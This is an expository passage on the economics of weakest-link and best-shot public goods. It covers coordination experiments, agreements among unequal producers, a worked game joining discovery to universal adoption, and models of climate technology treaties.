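The researchers then made effort free for the same groups, which has the same effect as the refund in the table above. Immediately, 84 per cent chose 7, and by the fifth round 96 per cent did. When effort cost 10 cents a unit again, it fell faster than before, with 84 per cent choosing the lowest level within five rounds. The students had evidently understood the game, but their success in the middle rounds did not carry over, which suggests that a guarantee of this kind must stay in place.

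Pairs behaved very differently from larger groups. When the same two people stayed together, 90 per cent of the students reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the researchers changed the pairs every round, efforts drifted with no clear trend. Part of the difference between pairs and larger groups is arithmetic. If a student is choosing between 7 and 1 and expects everyone else to do the same, 7 is worth choosing only if there is at least an even chance that nobody else picks 1. In a pair, that requires a 50 per cent chance that the other person chooses 7, but in a group of sixteen it requires about a 95 per cent chance for each of the fifteen others.

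Crawford adds an explanation based on learning. In a large group, one person who drops to low effort immediately makes low effort the better choice for everyone else. When people play in changing pairs, that person affects only one partner at a time, and high effort remains the better choice as long as most people choose it. In related experiments, payoffs depended on the median effort in groups of nine, and in some sessions also in groups of 27. Efforts settled at the median of the first round and did not fall to the bottom. The collapse therefore seems to require both a large group and the weakest-link rule.

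Imitation can keep a group's contributions low. Croson, Fatas and Neugebauer (2005), in *Conditional cooperation in two public goods games*, compared the weakest-link game with the standard game, in which contributions add up. In the standard game, people matched what the others gave. In the weakest-link game, they matched the lowest contribution. The others therefore give less when one person drops below the rest, but don't give more when one person rises above them.

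In *Excludability*, Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015) tested whether punishing the lowest contributors would make people contribute more. Economics students in Valencia played for ten rounds in teams of four. Each student kept whatever they did not contribute and also received twice the team's output. In some teams, the rules denied the lowest contributors their share of that output. When output depended on the average or the highest contribution, these teams began contributing everything almost immediately. When it depended on the lowest, exclusion increased contributions substantially only if the remaining members received the excluded members' shares.

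If all four members contribute 5, each receives 10 from the team. If one member then raises her contribution to 6, the other three are excluded, but she still receives only 10 because the lowest contribution is still 5. She gets 40 if she also receives their shares. Exclusion alone does not protect members who contribute more, because an excluded laggard still sets the level for everyone else. Exclusion is also impossible for a pure public good, because nobody can withhold its benefit.

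Setting an example is a gentler approach. In *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt (2013) had one member of a four-person group choose publicly before the others. This could help a group do better but did not guarantee it. A leader's high choice removes the followers' doubt about the leader, but each follower still cannot be sure what the other two will choose.

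### Promises and unknown thresholds

Real producers can talk to each other, but they may not know how much effort is enough. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, studied communication and this kind of uncertainty in groups of ten at a laboratory in Vienna. Each person had 20 tokens. The first ten tokens a person gave cost them 10 cents each, and the rest cost 50 cents each. Every token given paid 5 cents to each member. If the group missed a threshold, everyone lost €15.

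Under the weakest-link rule, every member had to reach the threshold. In some groups, everyone knew it was 15 tokens. In others, it was equally likely to be any whole number from 10 to 20. Under the sum rule, only the group's total mattered, and the thresholds were ten times as high. Everyone played once without communicating and learned nothing about the result. They then joined new groups, where each person proposed a group total and made a nonbinding pledge of a personal contribution before choosing how much to contribute.

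| Rule and threshold | Chance of success without pledges | Chance of success with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, known | 30% | 90% |
| Weakest link, unknown | 2% | 15% |
| Sum, known | 30% | 60% |
| Sum, unknown | 37% | 50% |

With a known threshold, pledges worked better under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule. Under the weakest-link rule, 77 per cent gave exactly what they had pledged, compared with 52 per cent under the sum rule. This makes sense because, under the weakest-link rule, breaking the promise costs a person €15 once everyone else has given 15. Under the sum rule, somebody might hope that others will make up the difference.

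The payoffs in Vienna also made trust fairly easy. Giving 15 tokens cost €3.50 and returned 75 cents to the giver, so a person risked €2.75 to avoid losing €15. That is worthwhile if there is at least an 18 per cent chance that all nine others will do the same. The Texas students needed a 50 per cent chance and had to rely on more people, so the success of pledges in Vienna does not show that they would have worked in Texas.

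Weakest-link groups did much worse when the threshold was unknown, although in theory they need not have. When the threshold is known, the only equilibria in which everyone gives the same amount are 0 and 15. When it is unknown, 0 and every common contribution from 10 to 20 are equilibria, so people have no obvious number to settle on. The most common pledge was 20, which would have made success certain if everyone had kept to it, but the most common contribution was 15. Even when the threshold could only be 14, 15 or 16, the weakest-link groups with pledges succeeded 46 per cent of the time instead of 90 per cent.

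Average contributions hardly changed, so a few people caused the damage. With pledges and a wide range of possible thresholds, 5 per cent of the weakest-link participants gave nothing. Spread at random, they would appear in about 40 per cent of groups of ten, by the same arithmetic as for the producers who adopt with probability 0.95. In the experiment, 40 per cent of groups were certain to fail because a member gave less than 10 tokens.

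Each of these results comes from about ten groups, and the rise from 2 to 15 per cent could be due to chance. People also do not always keep their pledges. Carlsson and colleagues contrast their results with earlier experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, where people under the sum rule with an uncertain threshold contributed only about half of what they had pledged. Participants in those experiments had played practice rounds, which may have taught them not to trust each other.

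### When only the laggard knows its costs

The participants in these experiments had identical payoffs and knew it. Producers usually know their own adoption costs better than they know anyone else's, so they may be unsure whether others will adopt, even if they expect them to act sensibly. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011) analyses a weakest-link game in which each actor knows only its own cost per unit, c, and the range of costs the others might have.

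If everybody were certain to match it, an actor would increase its contribution until the benefit of one more unit had fallen to c. But the extra unit is useful only if everyone else contributes at least as much. Let H(c) be the chance that all the others have costs below c, v the benefit and v′ the benefit of a further unit. In the best equilibrium, wherever contributions fall as costs rise, an actor with cost c contributes the amount g for which

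v′(g) = c / H(c)

The possibility that somebody else has a higher cost therefore acts like an increase in one's own cost.

For example, let the benefit from level G be G − G²/2, and let costs lie between 0 and 1, with a chance of √c that a given actor's cost is below c. An actor with a cost of 0.25 would prefer a level of 0.75. With one other actor, whose cost is below 0.25 half the time, it behaves as if its own cost were 0.5 and contributes only 0.5. The average level is one third, compared with one half if the two knew each other's costs and played the best equilibrium. With a third actor, the chance that both of the others have costs below 0.25 is only a quarter, so this actor's effective cost is 1 and it contributes nothing. Actors with any other cost also contribute nothing, so the level is always zero. If the three knew each other's costs and played the best equilibrium, the average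 level would be 0.4.

Talking can solve this problem, even if nobody can check what the others report. If actors can report their exact costs, there is an equilibrium in which they all tell the truth and do as well as if their costs had been public. Everyone then contributes the amount that the highest-cost actor prefers. That actor would hurt itself by exaggerating its cost and would gain nothing by understating it, since its own contribution would still be the lowest.

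Actors stop reporting honestly if their messages can convey only whether their costs are likely to be high or low. Such messages leave some doubt, so any actor would like to encourage the others by saying that its own costs are likely to be low. A general statement of commitment to safety may therefore be much less useful than a detailed account of what a measure would cost.

Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, show that lowering one actor's likely costs benefits everyone. They therefore propose transferring technology, but also give cases in which it achieves nothing. These can occur when c / H(c) does not rise steadily with c, as happens if very low costs are too rare.

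### Agreements among unequal producers

Caparrós and Finus ask whether an agreement can raise the level above what the laggard would choose. Each actor first decides whether to join. The members then choose the level that is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses for itself. The agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. A member that considers leaving expects the remaining members to choose their level again without it.

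Caparrós and Finus assume throughout that actors always reach the best equilibrium open to them. Under that assumption, an agreement changes nothing when the actors are identical, because they all already prefer the same level. But the Texas students also had identical interests, and most of them ended up at the worst equilibrium. Identical producers may well need a treaty to reassure each of them that the others will do their part.

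When actors differ and cannot pay each other, the only stable agreements leave the level unchanged. An agreement that raised it would have to include the laggard, who would be worse off and would leave. If members can pay each other, at least one agreement that raises the level is always stable. The laggard and one stronger partner can gain jointly by moving to a level between the two they prefer, and the partner can pay the laggard a share of the gain. If others want to join, the larger agreement is also stable.

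Whether every producer would sign depends on how the producers differ. The next table compares the five laboratories with a mirror-image group, in which one laboratory is unusually keen instead of unusually reluctant. Both groups have an average preferred level of 8.8.

| | Four prefer 10, one prefers 4 | Four prefer 7.6, one prefers 13.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Level without an agreement | 4 | 7.6 |
| Level if all five agree | 8.8 | 8.8 |
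| Total gain from agreement by all five | 57.6 | 3.6 |
| Stable if members can pay each other? | No | Yes |

In the group with one laggard, that laboratory would need a payment of 11.5 to make up for what it loses by staying. If one of the four keen laboratories left, the remaining members would still keep the level at 8.5, so the one that left would lose only 0.4. The four together would therefore pay at most 1.6 rather than leave, far less than the laggard needs. In the mirror-image group, the keen laboratory would lose 6.5 by leaving, which is more than the 2.9 the other four together need to stay.

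Caparrós and Finus find the same pattern more generally and call it a paradox. An agreement is easiest to hold together when most members want nearly the same level of the public good and one wants much more, but then it achieves little. When one member wants far less than the others, an agreement would achieve the most but is also the hardest to hold together.

The outcome in this example is better than the paradox suggests, because an agreement need not include everyone. If the laggard signs with just one of the four keen laboratories, the two choose level 7, and the other three match it out of self-interest. This brings 49.5 of the possible 57.6. The agreement is stable if the partner pays the laggard at least 4.5, and the partner can afford up to 13.5.

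The payment works only if someone can enforce it and both sides know what adoption costs the laggard. Barbieri and Malueg found honest reporting in a game without payments, but a laggard whose compensation depended on its reported cost would have a reason to exaggerate. Each keen laboratory would also prefer another to sign the agreement with the laggard, because the one that signs keeps at most 41 after paying, while the three that stay outside get 45.5 each.

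## The two stages joined in one game

Work on disease comes close to a joint model of discovery and adoption. *COVID-19 Activities* (2023) treats discovering a vaccine as a best-shot task and says that success creates a weakest-link task, because a country with too few inoculations puts all the others at risk from new variants. But it solves a separate game for each task. In its weakest-link game, two countries each gain 7 if both act, and acting costs each of them 5. In its best-shot game, one unit of research also brings each country 7 and costs 5. Each task looks worthwhile on its own, but solving the games separately can count one benefit twice. If the 7 were the same benefit in both games, a country that did the research and then inoculated would spend 10 to gain 7, and the two countries together would spend 15 to gain 14.

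Other models cover only adoption. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, assumes that a fully effective vaccine already exists. Caparrós and Finus (2020), writing *The Corona-Pandemic* before there was a Covid vaccine, expected that supplying one to everybody would become a weakest-link task, but left the search for it out of their model. Avramopoulos (2012), in *Architectural innovation*, asks why better Internet protocols fail to spread, and sees the bottleneck as deploying new technologies profitably, not devising them. Some models of climate treaties put research before adoption, but they add up everyone's research. No published model seems to join a strict maximum to a strict minimum, so the game below combines parts that economists have published separately.

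### Rules and solution

Each actor i first chooses dᵢ, which is 1 if it pays for the discovery and 0 if it does not. Everyone then sees whether the discovery exists, and each actor chooses aᵢ, which is 1 if it adopts the method and 0 if it refuses. The level of the good is

S = max(d₁, … dₙ) × min(a₁, … aₙ)

so S is 1 if at least one actor has paid for the discovery and all of them adopt it. Otherwise S is 0. Actor i receives

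bᵢS − Fdᵢ − kᵢaᵢ

where bᵢ is its benefit, F the cost of the discovery and kᵢ its own cost of adoption.

Backward induction starts with adoption. If nobody has made the discovery, there is nothing to gain from adopting. If somebody has, an actor that expects all the others to adopt gains bᵢ − kᵢ by adopting too. Full adoption is therefore an equilibrium only if

bᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every actor

Now go back to the discovery stage and suppose that everyone expects full adoption. An actor will pay for the discovery if nobody else is going to and its benefit covers both of its costs. So at least one actor j must have

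bⱼ − kⱼ ≥ F

The group as a whole gains from the discovery whenever the differences bᵢ − kᵢ sum to more than F, which is a much weaker condition. Voluntary provision can therefore fail even when the group would gain, either because one actor's difference is negative, however large the others are, or because no single actor's difference is large enough to cover F.

### One laggard and no research

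In a group of five actors, the benefits are 30, 20, 20, 10 and 4. Adoption costs each actor 6, and the discovery costs 20. If one of them made the discovery and all adopted it, the group would gain 34, which is the total benefit of 84 minus 30 for adoption and 20 for the discovery.

E would spend 6 to gain 4, so it refuses. The other four would then spend 6 each and gain nothing, so they refuse too. A can work this out before doing any research, so it keeps its 20, nobody makes the discovery, and everyone gets zero.

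If the method costs E only 3, the outcome is very different.

| Actor | Benefit | Adoption cost | Gain if another actor pays for the discovery | Gain if it pays itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 6 | 24 | 4 |
| B | 20 | 6 | 14 | −6 |
| C | 20 | 6 | 14 | −6 |
| D | 10 | 6 | 4 | −16 |
| E | 4 | 3 | 1 | −19 |

All five actors can now adopt without loss, and only A would gain by making the discovery itself. The net gains are 4 for A, 14 each for B and C, 4 for D and 1 for E, a total of 37. Although A has by far the largest benefit, its net gain only equals D's.

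Cutting E's adoption cost by 3 raised the total from 0 to 37. A cut of 1 would have left the total at 0, because E would still have refused to adopt at a cost of 5. Research in this game starts when the laggard's cost falls below its benefit, rather than growing steadily as adoption costs fall.

A weaker method can therefore do more good than a better one. Suppose researchers could instead look for a method that gives only 80 per cent of the benefit but costs each actor 3 to adopt. E would gain 3.2 − 3 = 0.2, so it would adopt. A would gain 24 − 3 = 21, just enough to cover the research, and the group would gain 32.2. The full-strength method, which costs each actor 6 to adopt, brings the group nothing. The Johnson & Johnson Covid vaccine is a real parallel. According to *COVID-19 Activities*, it was less effective than the mRNA vaccines, but it needed fewer doses and less cold storage, which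 made it useful in some developing countries.

### How sure the discoverer must be

Even when the method costs E only 3, nobody adopting is still an equilibrium of the adoption stage, because anyone who adopted alone would pay for nothing. So A cannot take adoption for granted. If it pays for the discovery and everyone adopts, it gets 24 back. If nobody adopts, it loses 20. With p as the probability of full adoption, paying is worthwhile if

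24p ≥ 20, and so p ≥ 20/24, or about 83 per cent

This assumes that A learns whether the others will adopt before it spends its own 6 on adoption. If it has to adopt without knowing, it risks 26 for a benefit of 30, so it needs to be 87 per cent sure that the others will adopt.

Once the method exists, the actors need less confidence than that. Each should adopt if the chance that all the others will adopt is at least its own cost of adopting divided by its benefit, which is 20 per cent for A, 30 per cent for B and C, 60 per cent for D and 75 per cent for E. Suppose each actor independently has a 5 per cent chance of failing to adopt, perhaps through a mistake. The chance that the other four all adopt is then 81 per cent, which is enough even for E, so all five would try to adopt. But 81 per cent is too low for A to do the research, so the group may never look for a method that all its members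 would try to use.

Mistakes of this kind are also part of Caparrós and Finus's explanation for the collapse of effort in weakest-link experiments. In their model, everyone errs now and then, and errors that lose a player little are more common than errors that lose a lot. Playing safe then becomes sensible, and nearly everyone ends up making the lowest effort.

If the research might fail, A must be more confident of adoption before doing it. When the search has a 90 per cent chance of success, A needs to be about 93 per cent sure of full adoption, since 20/(24 × 0.9) is 0.93. If the chance of success is below 83 per cent, A will not do the research even if adoption is certain.

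Risk aversion would raise all these thresholds. Avramopoulos thinks it is a plausible reason why Internet protocols that need many adopters keep failing, and he proposes insuring those who adopt. In our example, E might pay a premium of 0.5 to an insurer, who pays E 3.6 if anybody refuses. E then gets 0.5 if everyone adopts and 0.1 if somebody refuses. Both are better than the zero it gets by refusing. If the others can buy similar policies, they all have reason to adopt. But then nobody needs the insurance, because E gets 1 by adopting without it. Avramopoulos argues that offering the insurance can, in principle, bring about adoption even if nobody buys it. The offer would also give A a reason to do the research, although none of the insurer's money funds it. Like a refund for adopters, however, the policy would not make adoption worthwhile for E if adopting really costs it 6.

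Seeing what others have done can replace insurance. Varian shows that when actors move in turn and observe earlier moves, only the best weakest-link equilibrium survives. Suppose A, B, C and D have adopted and E moves last. E gains 1 by adopting, so it does. D can foresee this, so it adopts too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier actor. A can therefore expect everyone to adopt, so it pays for the research. The risk that nobody adopts thus arises mainly when actors must decide at about the same time or cannot see what the others have done.

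But this argument requires A to know what adoption costs E. If A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the cost is 6 rather than 3, it can be only 80 per cent sure of full adoption, and it will not pay for the research.

Before the research, E may not know its adoption cost either, and an early promise to adopt can then help both actors. Suppose the method is equally likely to cost E 1 or 6, and adopting it brings E a benefit of 4. If E is free to decide later, it will refuse half the time, so A does no research and E gets nothing. If E binds itself in advance, A is sure of full adoption and does the research. E's expected cost is then 3.5, so it gains 0.5 on average. But if the cost turns out to be 6, E would do better to break its promise, so the promise works only if somebody can enforce it.

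People seem to respond to uncertainty in opposite ways in the two stages. In the experiments reported in Kelsey and Le Roux's *Dragon Slaying with Ambiguity*, people tended to contribute more than the equilibrium amount in best-shot games and less in weakest-link games. When they could not tell what the other player would do, they often chose the safe option, which in a best-shot game is to do the work oneself. In the joint game, doing the research is not safe, because somebody may refuse to adopt the result. Experiments on discovery alone may therefore overstate people's willingness to contribute to research whose value also depends on adoption.

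### What a lack of research can mean

In the joint game, everyone waiting for somebody else to pay for a discovery is only one possible reason that nobody pays, so an observer can't infer it from the lack of payment alone.

| Discovery cost | E's adoption cost | Possible gain for the group | Who would pay for the discovery | Effect of a grant that covers all of the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
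| 20 | 6 | 34 | Nobody, because E would refuse to adopt | The method exists but nobody uses it |
| 30 | 3 | 27 | Nobody, because even A would gain only 24 | All five can adopt |
| 12 | 3 | 45 | A, B or C, but each would rather wait | All five can adopt, without delay |
| 20 | 3 | 37 | A, if it is confident of adoption | The grant replaces A's own spending |

Actors free ride on research only in the third row, where each could profitably pay for it but hopes that another will. In the top row, actors have no reason to wait for someone else to do the research. Even if B received the finished method for free, B would gain nothing, because E would not adopt it.

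If actors expect one of them to refuse to adopt a discovery, they therefore have no reason to research it, and a larger benefit to the actor that wants it most does not change this. With E's adoption cost at 6, A would do no research even if its benefit rose from 30 to 300, unless it could also pay E to adopt. Public statements about how much a discovery would be worth are thus a poor guide to whether anybody will fund it.

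How producers responded to earlier methods can help tell the cases apart. If a method was free and effective but some producers never used it, refusal is the more likely obstacle, and paying for more research of the same kind will probably not help. If all of them adopted it quickly, the obstacle is more likely to be the cost of research or the hope that somebody else will pay for it. If research starts after adoption becomes easier for the laggard, with no new money for research, the case fits the top row of the table and not the second or third.

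Lower adoption costs do not always lead to more research. Suppose the discovery costs 15 and E's adoption cost is 3. Only A would pay for the discovery, since B and C gain just 14 from the method. If the adoption cost of the other four then falls from 6 to 3, B and C gain 17 each, so they could also profit from paying. The discovery is now more valuable to almost everyone, but the change has also created the volunteer's dilemma, because A, B and C each have a reason to wait for another to pay.

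### If partial adoption has some value

So far, one refusal has made the method worthless. Now suppose the group keeps some protection when only E refuses, but still loses all of it if A, B, C or D refuses. The discovery again costs 20.

| Protection if only E refuses | Total gain if E's adoption cost is 3 | Total gain if E's adoption cost is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37 | 0 |
| 20% | 37 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
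| 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 31.6 | 31.6 |

If E would refuse anyway, partial protection can only help, but A will pay for the discovery only if at least 87 per cent of the protection remains, because 30 times the remaining protection must cover A's total cost of 26. At 70 per cent, the other four would adopt the method if they had it, but none of them would pay to find it.

If E's cost is 3, partial protection can make things worse. Under the strict rule, E adopts because it would lose its whole benefit of 4 by refusing. If the others can provide half the protection without E, it gets 2 by refusing and only 1 by adopting. So E refuses, and D then refuses too because half of D's benefit is less than its adoption cost. The research that A would have paid for under the strict rule no longer happens. For any level of partial protection between 25 and 87 per cent, everybody would be better off under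 the strict rule, where E's refusal would leave them with nothing.

In Arce and Sandler's weaker-link game with fast-falling benefits, one player leaves the work to the other for a similar reason. A second contribution costs 2 but raises each player's benefit only from 3 to 4.

Vaccination raises the same problem. In Barrett's model, a disease disappears from a country once the vaccinated share of its population reaches 1 − 1/R₀, where R₀ is the number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. For polio, R₀ is about 6, so the share is about 83 per cent. The disease is eradicated worldwide when the country with the lowest share reaches that level. Until then, each country's vaccinations also protect its neighbours, which respond by vaccinating less. The last country with the disease faces little risk from abroad, so it has less reason to eliminate it. Barrett concludes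 that coordination will not always be enough to achieve eradication, even when eradication would be best for the world.

The example is more favorable to adoption than it might be, because A, B, C and D are all essential. If each of the five adopters supplied a fifth of the protection, adopting would be worth 6 to A, 4 to B and C, 2 to D and 0.8 to E. None of them would gain more than its cost, so the method would go unused even if it were free. When protection can be partial, a single holdout can no longer block all of it, but everyone else also has less reason to adopt.

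### If the discoverer can shut others out

A discoverer might be able to keep others from using the method, or to protect itself and its partners from those who refuse to adopt it, and these two abilities have almost opposite effects.

Suppose adoption costs E 6, but A, B, C and D can cut themselves off from the harm caused by E's refusal. Only the lowest effort among the four now matters to them. They all adopt, A pays for the discovery, and the group gains 36. That is 2 more than if E had adopted as well, because adoption would have cost E 6 and brought E only 4. The separation may also have a cost, and if A has to pay more than 4 for it, the research is no longer worthwhile. Caparrós and Finus report experiments by Riedl and colleagues in which players could exclude others from the group that shared a weakest-link good, and these groups could reach the best outcome. Travel bans during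 the pandemic followed the same idea, though Caparrós and Finus wonder how well such bans can work for long in a connected world.

If the others cannot separate themselves from E, keeping the method from E would be self-defeating, because everyone needs E to use it. For the same reason, a patent is less useful to the discoverer than usual. A seller of ordinary goods can raise the price, lose a few customers and still earn more. But if A charges every user the same licence fee and E's adoption cost is 3, a fee of 2 makes E refuse, and A loses both the fees and its own protection. The highest fee E will accept is 1, which brings in 4 from the other four actors. That income raises the discovery cost A could afford from 24 to 28.

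If A could charge each user a different fee, it could collect up to 14 each from B and C, 4 from D and 1 from E. It would then be willing to pay up to 57 for the discovery, its full value to the group. But A would have to know how much each user gains. The users would also have little reason to adopt, since almost all of their gain would go to A and they would still lose their adoption costs if anyone refused.

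### If discovery brings a private lead

Research can also bring the discoverer prestige, customers or skills that do not depend on anyone adopting the method. If these private benefits are worth more to each actor than the research cost of 20, all five may do the research even when E's adoption cost is 6 and nobody will use the result. They would spend a total of 100 on the same discovery and still have no protection. A large amount of research is therefore not good evidence of future protection, just as a small amount is not good evidence of free riding. *COVID-19 Activities* suggests private incentives as one possible reason why the United States, China and Russia each developed their own vaccines.

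With a smaller lead, more actors could profit from making the discovery, but they may still prefer to wait for someone else to make it. When E's adoption cost is 3 and the lead is worth 10, B and C could also profit from making the discovery. But B would gain 4 by making it and 14 by leaving it to another actor.

The lead may last only while nobody else has the method, as with a technique that makes one firm's products more dependable than its rivals'. The discoverer then has to choose between keeping the lead and sharing the method so that everyone is protected. If the lead is worth 22, A would share the method, because full adoption is worth 24 to A, while B would keep it secret, because full adoption is worth only 14 to B. Either actor would gain more than the research costs, so the outcome depends on who discovers the method first. If B does, and A cannot repeat the discovery, B gains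 2 and the group misses the total gain of 37 that A's discovery would have brought.

### Attack and defence

Some models combine the two rules by applying one to each of two opposing sides. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad 2007) models a defender who must hold every front (weakest link) against an attacker who needs to win only one (best shot). When there are many fronts, the defender's payoff is zero, even if it has an advantage at each of them. A defender with a 90 per cent chance of holding any one front, for example, has only a 35 per cent chance of holding ten. In the model, the defender sometimes surrenders without making any effort.

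This can look like the equilibrium in which nobody adopts, but the cause is different. Clark and Konrad's defender is a single player with no partners to reassure, and it gives up because an opponent makes its effort not worthwhile. In the joint game, nobody wants the good to fail, and each actor faces both rules in turn. Promises, visible adoption and insurance can help these actors, but they would not make an attacker less hostile.

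In Varian's model of one defender and one attacker, the outcome depends on the difference between their efforts. If defending costs less relative to the defender's stake than attacking does relative to the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If attacking costs relatively less, the defender has to do all it can. Varian's conclusion that the attacker gives up also requires a limit on the attacker's strength. Each further unit of attack in his model does more damage than the one before, so a massive attack might be worthwhile when a small one would not.

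An attacker can also change the rule that governs adoption. Suppose the method prevents any harm that would begin at an actor who has adopted it. If harm comes from accidents, which are equally likely to begin at any of the five actors, adoption by everyone except E prevents four-fifths of it. But an attacker who knows that E has refused will target E, so the other four adoptions won't prevent the harm.

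## Models of research followed by adoption in climate treaties

The published models closest to the joint game come from the economics of climate treaties. Countries first pay for research into a technology that emits no greenhouse gases, and each country then decides whether to adopt it. These models usually differ from the joint game in two assumptions. First, the countries' research adds up, so several countries can share a cost that none would bear alone. Second, each adoption reduces the damage to every country, whether or not the others adopt, and this partial protection makes refusing to adopt more tempting.

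### Why a cheaper technology may achieve less

Scott Barrett concluded in *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (2006) that a treaty about a breakthrough technology generally could not do better than one that limits emissions, with one exception. In his model, the research costs M in total, and adoption then costs each country a fixed amount c.

*Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?* (Hoel and de Zeeuw, 2009) scales benefits so that each adoption is worth 1 to every country, including the adopter. With ten countries, an adoption is worth 10 to the group but only 1 to the country that pays for it. If the cost of adopting, c, is between 1 and 10, all ten should adopt, but none will do so by itself.

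Suppose the members of a treaty decide together whether to adopt. If k countries join and all adopt, each gains k and pays c, so they adopt only if k is at least c. When c is 2.4, adoption requires at least three members. With three, each member gains a net 0.6, while each of the seven outsiders gains 3 without paying anything. A member that left would lose its 0.6, because the other two would not adopt. A fourth country would get 1.6 by joining but gets 3 by staying out. The only stable treaty therefore has three members.

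| Adoption cost c | Members of the stable treaty | Each member gains | Each outsider gains | Total gain | Total gain if all ten adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 22.8 | 76 |
| 5.4 | 6 | 0.6 | 6 | 27.6 | 46 |
| 8.4 | 9 | 0.6 | 9 | 14.4 | 16 |

A treaty gets many signatories only when cooperation would bring little gain. *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies* (Barrett 2010) finds the same pattern for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air at a constant cost. The table also shows that cutting the adoption cost from 5.4 to 2.4 raises the possible gain from cooperation but lowers the actual gain. At the lower cost, a group of just three countries can benefit from adopting, so the other seven can stay out.

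Small treaties also reduce what countries will pay for research. In Barrett's 2006 model, countries fund the research before they know which of them will join the treaty. With c at 2.4, each can expect to gain 2.28 on average, so together they would pay at most 22.8 for the research, although it would be worth 76 if all ten adopted the result. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett 2008) gives the real example of carbon capture and storage, which countries have little reason to research unless they expect power stations to use it. That use depends on the incentives to cut emissions. Countries have invested in nuclear fusion, by contrast, because it would also bring national benefits unrelated to the climate.

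### When each adopter lowers the cost for the others

The exception that Barrett found is a technology with increasing returns to adoption, which means that it becomes cheaper or more useful as more countries adopt it. If m other countries adopt, his formula for the cost to one more country is

c × (N − m)/N

where N is the number of countries and c is now the cost of adopting alone. Barrett's model also lets countries cut emissions with existing technology, but we can leave that out here.

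With ten countries and c at 2.4, adopting costs a country 2.4 if it acts alone, 1.2 if five others adopt, 0.96 if six do and 0.24 if all nine do. Its own benefit is 1 in each case, so adopting is worthwhile once six others have done it. Six is therefore the tipping point. If a treaty gets six countries to adopt, the other four will follow out of self-interest without signing it, and the ten together gain 97.6. Once the other nine have adopted, a country that refuses saves 0.24 but loses 1, so free riding leaves it worse off.

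*Tipping Climate Negotiations* (Heal and Kunreuther 2011) calls a group of countries a "tipping set" if their switch induces everyone else to switch. In this example, any six countries form a tipping set, but a country that goes first still loses if nobody else adopts. Barrett's 2008 article describes a "double penalty" for a lone adopter, which pays for benefits that go mostly to others and also pays the very high cost of using a technology that nobody else uses.

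Increasing returns can bring this game close to the joint game's strict minimum. For example, if adopting costs a country 5.4 alone, 1.08 with eight others and 0.54 with nine others, each country adopts only if all the others do. One firm refusal is then enough to stop the other nine from adopting. It does so by raising the cost of adopting, rather than by destroying the benefit as in the joint game.

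One of Barrett's examples of increasing returns is the international equipment standards for oil tankers, which were meant to reduce the oil that ships discharge with their ballast water. *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Narita and Wagner, 2017) summarizes his account, in which the new equipment became more valuable to tanker owners as more ports complied. Narita and Wagner expect similar effects from hydrogen vehicles, which need a fuel network, and from pipelines for captured carbon dioxide, which cost each user less if more users share them. They also credit Barrett with the argument that such a technology can be the better choice even if it costs more than the alternatives, because it weakens the incentive to free ride.

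### Research that makes adoption worthwhile

Hoel and de Zeeuw drop Barrett's assumption that adoption has a fixed cost. In their model, the adoption cost c(M) falls as total research M rises, though each further unit of research lowers it by less. They go back to a technology without increasing returns, so an adopter's cost does not depend on how many others adopt.

Let M* be the amount of research that brings the adoption cost down to 1, a country's own gain from adopting. At that point, each country is willing to adopt whatever the others do. If each pays an equal share of the research, it gains

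N − 1 − M*/N

which is the benefit of N adoptions minus the costs of its own adoption and its share of the research. This is zero or more if M* is at most N(N − 1).

With ten countries and M* at 50, each country pays 5 for research and 1 for adoption and receives a benefit of 10, so it gains 4. If one country paid less for research, the total would fall below 50 and the adoption cost would stay above 1. Nobody would adopt, and that country would lose its gain of 4. If it paid more, it would spend more on the extra research than it saved on its own adoption. The equal split is therefore a Nash equilibrium, although no country would pay the whole 50 alone. Another equilibrium is for no country to do any research.

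Hoel and de Zeeuw set aside the possibility that countries pay unequal shares. Each country would pay up to 9 to save the project, so six countries could pay 8.33 each while the other four paid nothing, and none of the six would gain by cutting its share. The ten could also disagree over which six should pay. The waiting and free riding of the discovery stage can therefore return even when the research is a shared project.

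Another weakness is that, at exactly M*, a country's adoption cost equals its own benefit, so it gains nothing by adopting. If the research lowered the cost slightly less than expected, the countries would have spent 50 on a technology that none of them wanted to use, so a careful group would aim a little beyond M*.

Solar power is a real example of a technology becoming attractive to adopt without a treaty to enforce it. In *Getting to Zero*, a presentation on climate technology treaties, Barrett (2022) quotes the International Energy Agency's judgement that solar is becoming the cheapest way to generate electricity in most of the world. He also cites an estimate that public and private research account for 59 per cent of the fall in the cost of solar panels, economies of scale for 22 per cent and learning by doing for 7 per cent. Several countries contributed, so the history of solar power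 fits a model that sums many efforts better than it fits a best-shot model.

### Too much research or too little

The amount of research that countries fund voluntarily may not be the best amount for them as a group. They stop at M*, where each is just willing to adopt, whereas the best amount minimises N × c(M) + M, the total cost of adoption and research.

The next table assumes ten countries and an adoption cost of M*/M, so doubling the research halves the cost. A treaty's members divide the research among themselves and choose the amount that is best for them.

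| | M* = 4 | M* = 50 | M* = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research without a treaty | 4 | 50 | 0 |
| Research that would be best for all ten | 6.3 | 22.4 | 34.6 |
| Each country's gain without a treaty | 8.60 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Members of the stable treaty | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Research under the treaty | 6.0 | 21.2 | 31.0 |
| Each member's gain | 8.67 | 4.29 | 0.25 |
| The gain of each outsider | 9.33 | 9.00 | 8.00 |
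| Average gain under the treaty | 8.73 | 4.76 | 1.80 |
| Average gain if all ten cooperated | 8.74 | 5.53 | 3.07 |

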